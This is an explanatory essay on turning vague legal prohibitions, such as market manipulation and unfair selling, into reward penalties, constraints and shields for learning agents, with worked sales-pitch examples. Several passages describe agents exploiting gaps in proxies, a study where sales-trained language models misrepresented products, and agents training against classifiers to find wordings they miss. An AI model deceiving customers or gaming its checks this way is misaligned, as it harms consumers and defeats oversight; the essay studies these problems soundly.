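# Turning vague legal prohibitions into objectives and constraints for learning agents

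## What makes a legal prohibition hard to give to a learning agent

Many legal prohibitions use general words. Traffic law forbids careless driving and financial law forbids market manipulation, but in both fields the legislature largely leaves regulators and courts to decide which acts the words cover. In reinforcement learning (RL), a software agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes over many rounds to collect more reward. RL works only with quantities that a computer can calculate, so anyone who wants an RL agent to respect a general prohibition must put it in computable form.

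The owner of a share-trading program may want it to make money without manipulating the market. Making money is easy to specify because profit is already a number. Manipulation is harder because exchanges don't publish a figure for it and the law describes it only in words. The UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly market conditions, and US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Both examples appear in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020), a computer scientist's position paper that sorts laws by what they would require of a learning agent. "Disorderly" has no unit of measurement, and the order book (the exchange's list of outstanding offers) doesn't record intent. An order that a trader always meant to cancel looks the same there as one cancelled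 after a change of mind.

### What a learning agent works with

The usual model of RL divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state *s*, which for the trading program means prices, outstanding orders and its own holdings. The agent takes an action *a*, such as buying, cancelling or waiting, and receives a reward R(*s*, *a*), here the profit or loss. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's policy, for which the symbol is π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

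π* = arg max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

E is the average over all the ways events might unfold. The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a profit of £100 ten steps from now adds about £35 to the total.

The sum of rewards has no term for the law. If manipulative orders raise that sum, training makes them more frequent, even if nobody planned it. Ashton points out that a policy that breaks a law may be much less conspicuous than one that breaks a physical limit. A drone that hits a wall has plainly failed, but a trading program that has learned to mislead other traders may simply look profitable.

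### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker settles beforehand, from standards, whose content a court settles after somebody has acted. "Drive below 30 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work each requires. Rules usually take more work to create, since somebody has to investigate the conduct and draw the line. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to interpret them before acting and each court has to interpret them again afterwards.

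Whether a rule, such as a speed limit, is cheaper than a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The standard costs less in total below thirty applications, and the rule costs less above thirty. Speeding is so common that a fixed limit is worth writing. Careless driving takes many forms, most of them rare, and a legislature that tried to list them would spend its time on cases that seldom occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives a related reason for having such standards, that the conduct is too diverse for any single measurable criterion to serve the purpose of the law. For example, a speed limit of 30 prohibits driving at 35 on an empty road to reach a hospital, but permits driving at 29 past a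 school in fog.

Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is determined only after they act. This advantage of rules matters to anyone building an agent.

RL upsets this division of labour between lawmaker and court. A reward function has to return a number for every state and action that comes up in training, possibly millions of them, before any court has looked at the conduct. The developer who writes it therefore acts as a rule-maker even when the law is a standard, and has to do the work that the legislature avoided by not deciding in advance. Adding detail does not change this. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, and on that view a developer who replaces "carefully" with four hundred conditions has written a very complicated rule.

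### Open texture

There is an old argument that a developer could never finish defining a word like "manipulation". It draws on the idea of "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) restates his definition. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Waismann's example was "cat". People use the word without difficulty, but their use of it doesn't settle what to call a creature that behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead.

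Shapiro and Roberts illustrate open texture with the word "mother", an example they take from a dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, and people assumed this when they used the word. Once reproductive technology separated the two roles, the meaning of "mother" did not settle which woman it referred to. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears this way, when something speakers had taken for granted stops being true. The law of market manipulation also rests on assumptions, including that whoever places an order has some purpose in placing it. It is not obvious whether that assumption holds when a learned policy places the order.

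The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law, and his example is still the standard one. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. He wrote that the rule plainly covers a car, and asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others. Deduction from the rule can't settle these debatable cases. Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and that decision has to rest on something other than logic, such as a view of the rule's purpose.

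Even the core is less secure than it looks. Schauer (2008) recounts a reply by Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, who imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial. The opposite problem arose in the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A farmer had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor, and the law made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the Act, because iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry. Image-recognition software that perfectly identified vehicles in the ordinary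 sense of the word would not help decide either case.

Some of the openness of legal terms may be deliberate, rather than a flaw in language that better drafting or software could fix. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that it is better to apply rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion, whereas Waismann was writing about how words might fail under extreme, mostly hypothetical circumstances. If Bix is right, a developer who removes this openness makes a decision that the legal system had reserved for somebody else.

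RL also makes the extreme cases more likely to arise in practice. Training reinforces any conduct that earns reward, including conduct that no human trader has tried and no court has considered. The better the agent is at finding new strategies, the more often it may act in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the prohibition applies.

### Ambiguity, sliding scales and contested values

The word "vague" covers several problems that call for different treatment. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) discusses ambiguity, imprecision and contestability separately from open texture. It begins with an Ontario regulation that prohibits taking or possessing, in the Ottawa area, any bullfrog with a tibia shorter than five centimetres. The drafters seem to have deliberately avoided a phrase like "large bullfrog".

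The regulation is still ambiguous. "Person" might or might not include a company, and it is unclear whether the hunter has to be in the Ottawa area or only the frog. Ambiguous wording like this has two or more distinct readings, so a developer can pick one and switch if a court later picks another. But specifying a length in centimetres leaves some doubt too. Endicott imagines a curved tibia that measures four centimetres against a ruler and six with a tape.

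A term that describes a sliding scale can have a single reading and still lack a sharp cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a rule that driving on bald tyres counts as careless driving. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make a tyre bald. Repeating the second step leads to the absurd conclusion that no tyre is ever bald, but it is hard to say at which molecule the reasoning fails. In practice, lawmakers avoid the problem by setting a minimum tread depth. Waismann thought this kind of remedy distinguished vagueness from open texture. More accurate rules can fix the vagueness of words such as "heap" or "pink", but a term with open texture always leaves room for a doubt that nobody foresaw. A scale is relatively easy to turn into an objective for an agent. Any exact threshold will be arbitrary, but everyone agrees that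 less tread is worse, so the reward can fall gradually as the tyre wears down.

There is no such agreement about contested values. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies to AI the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts. These are concepts, such as fairness and democracy, whose proper use people permanently and legitimately dispute. Li also draws on a distinction between missing information and conflicting interpretations of the same information. Two people may know every fact about how a lender treats its applicants and still disagree about whether the treatment is fair, and more data will not resolve their disagreement. If a developer collects their judgments as training examples, the labels will conflict. The developer takes a side by adopting the majority view, or the view of whichever group they happened to hire.

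Open texture causes a different problem in the same training set. Even if the examples all agree, none of them covers the new case, and there is no established answer that a labeller could have written down.

### Encoding the law, judging conduct and learning a policy

Ashton divides the work of producing a law-abiding agent into three tasks. *Encoding* means describing the law in a form that a machine can interpret. *Determination* means deciding whether past or planned conduct breaks the encoded law. *Constrained policy learning* means keeping the agent within the law while it learns and acts, whether by a penalty on its reward, a constraint on its policy or a "shield" that blocks forbidden actions. The tasks generally come in that order, because determination requires an encoded law, and constrained policy learning requires a way to determine whether conduct breaks it.

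Laws can be hard to encode even without open texture. An inequality can express "below 30 miles per hour", but other laws need a language that can express sequence in time, probability, causation or intent, and in 2020 Ashton knew of no logic of the relevant kind that could express intent. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a design in which a separate reasoning program checks an AI system's proposed actions against a formal statement of the applicable norms before the system carries them out. The paper reports that obligation, permission and prohibition are far more complex to handle than they first seem. For instance, some duties apply only to someone who has already broken another duty, as when a company that has processed personal data unlawfully must erase it, and a simple logic easily turns such a pair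 of duties into a contradiction.

Determining whether conduct is prohibited then requires a link between what the agent observes and the terms in which the law is written. The trading program receives prices and order sizes, but the law is about disorder. Ashton assumes for the sake of argument that some function translates one into the other, and concedes that this is "not a given". Much of the difficulty lies in that translation. Researchers had been writing legislation as computer programs since the 1980s. Looking back on that work in *The Representation of Legal Contracts*, Daskalopulu and Sergot called the treatment of open-textured concepts the central problem in representing norms that classify things. Such concepts get their meaning from examples and court decisions, rather than from a statutory definition that could be copied into the program.

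How much an agent needs for all this depends on the structure of the law in question. Ashton distinguishes six types.

| Type of law | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Exceeding 30 mph in a town | A reading of the current state, and sometimes a forecast of the next |
| Caused state | Creating or contributing to a disorderly market | A causal model that separates the agent's own effects from other events |
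| Action sequence | Careless driving | A memory of past actions |
| Mixed | Causing death by careless driving | Memory, and often a causal model |
| Inchoate (an offence complete before any harm occurs) | Attempted murder | Memory, a causal model, and prediction of harm that may never happen |
| Intent-based | Spoofing | All of the above, and a definition of intent |

Most research on safe RL has dealt with forbidden states, because physical dangers usually take that form. A drone over a volcano is in danger whether it flew there or the wind blew it there. Legal prohibitions often depend on whether the agent caused the outcome. Ashton notes that the law generally prohibits causing death, not death itself. Similarly, markets can become disorderly for reasons unrelated to a trading program. If the developer deducts reward whenever this happens, regardless of who caused it, the program receives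 penalties for other people's conduct, which obscure the signal about its own.

In the standard model of RL, the policy depends only on the current state, so the agent has no memory and cannot tell whether the order it is placing completes a forbidden sequence. One remedy is to add a marker to the state that records whether a forbidden sequence has occurred. Ashton warns that this becomes inefficient when there are many laws. Twenty yes-or-no markers, for example, multiply the number of possible states by more than a million. The alternative is to let the policy depend on the whole history of what the agent has observed and done, which makes the search for a good policy much longer.

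The need for prediction rules out some popular methods, or at least makes them awkward. Many successful RL systems are "model-free", meaning that they learn which actions earn reward without learning what the actions lead to. Offences such as recklessness depend on whether a result was foreseeable, and a model-free agent does not predict results. Courts can, however, apply an objective test based on what an outside observer would have expected. Ashton concludes that the agent's model of the world should be accurate, because such a test would not excuse a distorted model in which unlawful acts look harmless.

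### Choosing a proxy

Ashton's scheme is a good guide to the machinery an agent needs, such as memory and a causal model, and Ashton acknowledges writing as a computer scientist and not a legal practitioner. But the scheme sorts laws by their structure and assumes their words are already understood. It treats careless driving as a forbidden sequence of actions, as if somebody had already listed the careless sequences. With a perfect memory and a flawless causal model, the trading program could work out that its own orders pushed a share price down four per cent in ten minutes, but whether that made the market disorderly would still be unclear.

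Formalizing a standard therefore means choosing a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the legal concept. A proxy for disorder might be the size of price swings within a minute. For the park, the proxy might be anything with wheels and a motor that weighs more than 100 kilograms. That would keep out cars, but it would also keep out some electric wheelchairs and let in a horse and cart. A park keeper would probably notice the mistake and let the wheelchair in. By contrast, training an RL agent tends to lead it towards the conduct that the definition missed, because the agent still collects any reward that such conduct earns. Evaluating a proxy, whether in trading, driving or advertising, means finding out what it leaves out and how likely an agent is to exploit the omission.

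## Unfair selling practices: penalty, constraint and shield compared on one example

Consumer law is useful for comparing ways of giving a prohibition to a learning agent, because lawmakers have tried to ban unfair selling with both a general standard and a list of named practices. Online shops also have a reason to use such agents, which can learn from thousands of conversations which message sells best.

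### The US test: injury, avoidability and net effect

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Section 5(n) of the Act (U.S. Code, 2018) restricts what the agency may call unfair. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it. Congress added this test in 1994, following a 1980 letter in which the FTC explained to two senators how it understood unfairness.

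According to the letter, Congress chose general words because any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date or leave loopholes. The FTC had also narrowed the standard. It had once asked whether conduct was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", but decided to stop relying on that question because such conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. This helps developers because people disagree less about injury than about ethics.

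Injury is also the easiest part of the test to quantify. The FTC usually means lost money, and seldom emotional harm, but it adds in a footnote that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Suppose a sentence that a sales agent uses repeatedly costs each customer 50 cents. The total loss is a trivial $5 across ten customers, but $5 million across ten million. A reward calculated separately for each conversation misses this difference unless the developer includes the scale of the whole operation.

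Whether consumers could reasonably have avoided an injury is harder to compute. The FTC concedes that they could in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product, but it doesn't expect them to take precautions that are too expensive to be practical. Some cases are still easy, such as the company whose servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. A seller who leaves out complex technical data is a more difficult case, because the omission makes it harder to choose well but may also lower the price. The FTC weighs such effects against each other and also counts the burden a remedy would place on society through paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate, but an agent's sales records won't contain those figures.

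### The EU's general clause and blacklist

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, combines a general standard with a list of banned practices. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice distorts behaviour if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. More specific provisions cover misleading and aggressive practices. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and these are the only ones that do not need case-by-case assessment.

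One entry in the annex bans falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time to get an immediate decision. A program with access to the shop's sales calendar could check most of that. But even this blacklist contains some standards. Its entry on bait advertising depends on whether the trader could supply "reasonable" quantities at the advertised price, and its entry on bait and switch requires an intention to promote a different product.

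Compliance with the general clause is much harder to measure. A developer might show a pitch to a thousand people, count how many it misled, and treat anything above 5% as unfair. The count could be useful evidence, but the Directive's preamble states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and leaves courts and authorities to judge the typical reaction. Checking facts isn't enough either, because accurate information can still mislead if its overall presentation is deceptive. The Directive also protects ordinary exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally, so a seller need not prove a slogan about the best coffee in the world.

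The division between what the blacklist covers and what is left to the general standard may soon change. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Directive. The proposal carries over the general clause and the existing blacklist, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that it would add a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a new part of the blacklist for deceptive design. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only twelve months after entering into force.

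The new part of the list would cover "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the broadcaster Euronews read the text before publication and counted ten banned practices, including false claims that a product is almost sold out. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) also lists such claims among the practices to be banned. Today a court would normally have to assess whether such a claim was likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Blacklisting the claim would remove that step.

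The Commission could extend the new part of the list without further legislation, whereas changing the present list requires revising the Directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but argue that it should cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital markets. They also leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved. If the Commission used the power, a check that developers wrote to match the list one year could be incomplete the next.

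### Three sales pitches

The determination step in Ashton's scheme needs a function that labels conduct legal or illegal, and nobody has one for unfair selling. A company can instead ask its lawyers how a court would probably rule.

An agent sells headphones and can choose among three pitches. The plain pitch describes the product and its price. The urgent pitch adds, truthfully, that the headphones are popular and presses the customer to order today. The false scarcity pitch tells the customer that only two pairs are left when the warehouse is full. The table gives an invented average profit for each pitch and a lawyer's estimate of the probability that a court would call it unfair. The last three columns show the profit minus that probability times a penalty, with a different penalty in each column.

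| Pitch | Profit | Probability of being unfair | Score at penalty 5 | Score at penalty 15 | Score at penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0.01 | 9.95 | 9.85 | 9.7 |
| Urgent | 14 | 0.20 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| False scarcity | 20 | 0.90 | 15.5 | 6.5 | −7.0 |

Without any legal term in its reward, the agent learns to use false scarcity every time.

### Penalizing the reward

The simplest remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the agent does what the law probably forbids:

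R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ · *p*(*s*, *a*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action is unlawful, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty, which the developer fixes before training. The agent then learns as usual, but from R′ instead of R.

The penalty λ determines which pitch the agent uses. False scarcity earns 6 more than the urgent pitch, but its probability of being unfair is 0.70 higher, so the two score equally when λ is 6 ÷ 0.70, or about 8.6. The urgent pitch earns 4 more than the plain one and its probability of being unfair is 0.19 higher, so those two score equally at about 21.1. The agent uses false scarcity when λ is below 8.6, the urgent pitch from 8.6 to 21.1, and the plain pitch above that. Because it switches only at these two points, raising λ from 8 to 9 changes the pitch in every conversation, but raising it from 9 to 21 has no effect.

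A penalty that works today can also stop working when business improves, because a large enough profit outweighs it. Suppose demand rises and false scarcity earns 40. A penalty of 25 used to be enough to make the agent choose the plain pitch, but false scarcity now scores 17.5 and the plain pitch 9.75. The agent goes back to claiming false scarcity, although neither the law nor the lawyer's opinion has changed.

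Developers of language models use this method when they combine a helpfulness score with a score for following rules. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI described one version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). A language model grades each answer against short written statements about its content, and the developers add the result to the reward. Somebody still has to decide how many points of helpfulness a broken rule should cancel out.

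### Constraining the policy

A developer may find it easier to state how much prohibited conduct is tolerable than to choose the right penalty for it, and the constrained Markov decision process is designed for this. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit *d* on the expected total cost. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, describes a method for training neural networks under such limits and tests it on simulated robots.

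If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ *d*

In the sales example, each conversation is a single step. The cost of a pitch is its probability of being unfair, and the company might set *d* at 0.10, or one expected violation in ten conversations.

A common way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

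L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − *d*)

This looks like the penalized reward, and λ does the same job, but here the training process adjusts it. Training alternates between two operations. It improves the policy for the current value of λ, and then it compares the policy's cost with the limit and updates λ, which in this role has the name "multiplier":

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − *d*))

The step size η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ rises when the agent goes over the limit, so violations are penalized more heavily, and falls when the agent stays under it, but never below zero.

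Suppose the step size is 10 and the agent finds the best pitch in each round. At λ = 0 it chooses false scarcity, whose cost of 0.90 is 0.80 over the limit, so λ rises to 8. The agent chooses false scarcity again, and λ rises to 16. The agent then switches to the urgent pitch, which is only 0.10 over the limit, so λ rises by 1 per round until it reaches 22. At 22 the agent chooses the plain pitch, which is 0.09 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.9. From then on, λ moves up and down around 21.1 as the agent switches between the plain and urgent pitches.

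Over many rounds, the agent uses the urgent pitch about 47% of the time, which brings the average cost to the limit of 0.10 and the average profit to 11.9. Using the urgent pitch every time would exceed the limit, and using the plain pitch every time would earn only 10. The best policy under a constraint may therefore have to choose at random, which is never necessary in the unconstrained model. The final multiplier of 21.1 means that loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would add about 0.21 to the profit from each conversation.

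The limit caps the total but doesn't control which violations make it up. If false scarcity earned 30 instead of 20, the most profitable policy within the same limit would use the plain pitch in about 90% of conversations and false scarcity in the other 10%. The company would fully comply with the constraint while telling one customer in ten a lie that its own lawyer considers almost certainly unlawful.

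*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, applied the method to language models. The researchers asked people to judge the helpfulness and the harmfulness of answers separately, and trained one model to predict each kind of judgment. They used predicted helpfulness as the reward and predicted harmfulness as the cost. A multiplier adjusted the balance between the two during training, so the researchers did not have to fix it in advance.

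### Shielding the agent

A shield leaves the reward unchanged and controls which of the agent's actions reach the environment. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the term to RL in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They built shields from a simplified model of the environment and a safety requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. A shield can act before the agent chooses, offering it only the permitted actions, or afterward, replacing any forbidden action.

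A shield checks each pitch the sales agent proposes before the customer sees it. When the agent proposes the false scarcity pitch, the shield compares its estimated probability of unfairness, 0.90, with a threshold, say 0.5. Because the estimate is above the threshold, the shield substitutes the plain pitch, and the customer sees only that. The agent receives the profit from the plain pitch, 10, and learns that proposing false scarcity earns no more than proposing the plain pitch. The urgent pitch, with an estimated probability of 0.20, passes the shield and earns 14. After enough rounds, the agent uses the urgent pitch every time.

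Profit has no effect on the shield, which blocks false scarcity whether it earns 20 or 2,000. But the shield treats all pitches below the threshold alike, so a pitch with a probability of 0.49 passes just as one with 0.01 does. If pushier messages sell better, an agent that can write its own pitches, instead of choosing among three, has an incentive to move towards 0.49.

A shield can also block the false scarcity pitch from the first training conversation, whereas an agent with a penalty or a multiplier usually learns to avoid a bad action by trying it and losing reward. If the company trained such an agent on live customers, some of them would hear the pitch before the agent learned to drop it. Ashton notes that an agent can try bad policies in a simulator with little consequence, but that it may behave badly after release if the simulator was unlike the real environment.

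The shield may not need a probability for a practice on a blacklist. It can compare the words "only two left" with the number in the stock database and block the sentence if they disagree. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for exact requirements of this kind. The Digital Fairness Act would bring this check closer to the law by naming false low-stock claims. The general clause would still apply to the rest of the message, where the shield would have to rely on estimates.

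Companies that run language models use a similar arrangement when they filter a model's output. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model generated from a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The output filter checks an answer while the main model is producing it and can stop the answer partway.

### A probability about one legal question

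The lawyer's 0.20 is the probability that a court would find the urgent pitches unfair, but the calculations so far have treated it as the share of them that are unfair. The pitches all use the same words in the same circumstances, so a court that found one unfair would presumably find them all unfair. Treating 0.20 as a share would be correct for some other dangers. If a delivery drone hits something on one flight in five, a hundred flights will produce about twenty collisions, and flying half as often will prevent about ten of them.

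In a thousand conversations, the constrained policy uses about 474 urgent pitches and 526 plain ones. The expected number of violations is 100, which meets the limit, but the actual number depends on how the court rules. If it accepts the urgent pitch, there will probably be no violations. If it rejects the pitch, there will be at least 474, or nearly half of all conversations. The policy meets the limit on average across the rulings the court might give, but the company will face only one of them.

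Mixing the pitches reduces the number of customers who hear a possibly unlawful message, which may reduce a fine, but it does not reduce the chance that the company is breaking the law. That chance is about 20% whether the urgent pitch appears in every conversation or in one out of a hundred. To keep it below 10%, the company would have to give up the urgent pitch completely. A shield with a threshold of 0.10 would do this, and the company would earn 10 per conversation instead of 11.9. Even with that threshold, the combined risk can be high when the agent has many pitches. If twenty practices each carry a 5% chance of being unlawful, and the legal questions are unrelated, the chance that at least one is unlawful is about 64%.

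The law does not allow a budget for violations either. Under the Directive, courts and authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader was careless. Keeping unfair pitches to a tenth of all conversations would not be a defence.

The limit cannot be zero in this example, because even the plain pitch has a 0.01 probability of being unlawful. Any company that advertises accepts some legal doubt, and it is ordinary prudence for its lawyers to approve a campaign when that doubt is small. Few lawyers, though, would approve a plan for a tenth of all messages to be unlawful. The expected-cost constraint uses the same number to limit both the doubt about a message and the share of messages that are unlawful.

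When a court rules on the urgent pitch, the probability that the pitch is unlawful moves close to 0 or 1, but a policy trained on the old estimate keeps behaving as before. With a penalty or a multiplier, the developer has to retrain the agent or replace its policy, whereas with a shield the developer only has to change one number. If the court ruled against the pitch, the shield will then block the next one.

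### Evidence that training for sales increases deception

The three-pitch agent lies because the numbers in the example make lying profitable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models also become less honest when trained to sell. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon and instructed them to stay truthful. Each model wrote two pitches for the same product. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained each seller model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the seller model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

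They trained on 1,024 products and tested on another 1,024. To measure dishonesty, they had GPT-4o compare each pitch with the product description and flag misrepresentations, under instructions based on the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices. The sales gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus the 50% expected if the two were equal.

| Model | Training | Sales gain (percentage points) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
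|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Imitation | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama | Imitation | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases despite the instruction to be truthful. Before training, one pitch for a watch case made no claim about the material. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft and flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

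The effect is less impressive than the paper's summary suggests. El and Zou report there that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but their results show that the sales figure comes from Llama trained by imitation and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative increase. If each test product received one pitch, flagged pitches rose from about 23 to about 27, a difference that could easily depend on which products were in the test set.

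Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half under imitation, but the model sold almost no better than before. This also complicates the idea that the models traded honesty for sales. Perhaps fine-tuning on enthusiastic sales copy makes a model less accurate even when the copy doesn't attract customers. If so, a penalty on false claims would barely reduce the company's sales, unlike in the three-pitch example.

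The persuasive gains carried over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training with text feedback and one from after. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants said the trained model's pitch made them more likely to buy.

With no penalty, the three-pitch agent lies in every conversation, but these models misrepresented the product in fewer than 3% of their pitches. They started out largely honest, trained only briefly, and could imitate only pitches they had already written. Longer training with a method that explores more widely might make them misrepresent the product more often, but the experiment did not test this.

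### How well classifiers detect dark patterns

All three methods need an estimate of *p*, and a company with thousands of different messages cannot ask a lawyer about each one. The usual substitute is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a new message is to be prohibited.

Much of the labelled material comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019), which found 1,818 instances of dark patterns in a search of about 11,000 shopping websites. *Dark Patterns in E-commerce* (Yada et al., 2022) combined the dark-pattern texts from that collection with an equal number of ordinary texts from shopping sites and trained several classifiers to tell them apart. The best, based on the language model RoBERTa, was right 97.5% of the time.

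That result came from a test in which half the texts were dark patterns. In a real shop they may be much rarer. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages are dark patterns and the classifier is right 97.5% of the time on both kinds. It will catch about 98 of the 100 but also flag about 248 of the 9,900 ordinary messages, so nearly three out of four flags will be mistakes. A shield that blocked every flagged message would mostly block honest sales talk. This is a practical concern at misrepresentation rates as low as those El and Zou measured.

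A classifier that reads only the text also cannot determine whether it is true. "Only two left" reads the same whether the shop has two pairs of headphones or two thousand. Mathur and colleagues found hundreds of low-stock messages but could prove only a small minority false, and only by examining how the websites generated the numbers. High accuracy on such texts therefore means only that a classifier recognizes a style of selling. In the three-pitch example, it could easily give the urgent pitch and the false scarcity pitch similar scores, although the lawyer put them at 0.20 and 0.90.

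Giving the classifier more information helps with this. In El and Zou's experiment, GPT-4o could compare the pitch with the product description, but it could establish only that a claim lacked support. The watch case may really have been silicone. Lack of support is still a useful proxy for what the law prohibits, because the Directive lets a court demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader cannot supply it. A sales agent that makes only claims it can document would satisfy that requirement, though it could still use documented facts to pressure a customer unfairly.

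Published accuracy figures also come from messages that people wrote without the classifier in mind. If a classifier misses 2.5% of unlawful messages, a human copywriter unaware of it will get about one unlawful message in forty past it. An agent that trains against the classifier can try thousands of wordings, collect more reward from the few it misses, and end up using those in every conversation.

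## Spoofing in a simulated stock market: a learned detector as penalty and filter

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) used a learned classifier to train a share-trading agent to avoid spoofing. US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent, but this agent was a table of numbers. The method appeared to work. The agent's average score on a spoofing detector fell by more than 90%, and it still made money.

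### What the law prohibits

Spoofing works because other traders watch the order book. Suppose a trader wants to sell shares for more than the current price. The trader places large bids (offers to buy) just below the best bid, where others can see them but probably won't trade with them. Other traders mistake these bids for real demand and raise their own. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the bids. Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, describe the case of Navinder Singh Sarao, who placed $200 million of orders betting on a fall, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times, and made $40 million.

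Congress banned spoofing in 2010 by amending the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and similar contracts. The Act defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. Byrd borrows this definition for a simulated stock market.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the Act, rejected requests to make an intent to manipulate part of the offence in its guidance (CFTC, 2013). Industry associations had warned that without it, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct. According to the law firm Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015), the offence still requires an intent to cancel, and recklessness is not enough. A single instance can be a violation, even if the order was partly filled. The ban on disrupting the market's closing period, in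 the same section of the Act, expressly covers reckless as well as intentional disregard for orderly trading.

In July 2013, the CFTC imposed its first penalty under the spoofing ban, $2.8 million against Panther Energy Trading and its principal, Michael Coscia, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Update Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*. By Byrd's count, the agency filed and resolved 16 cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

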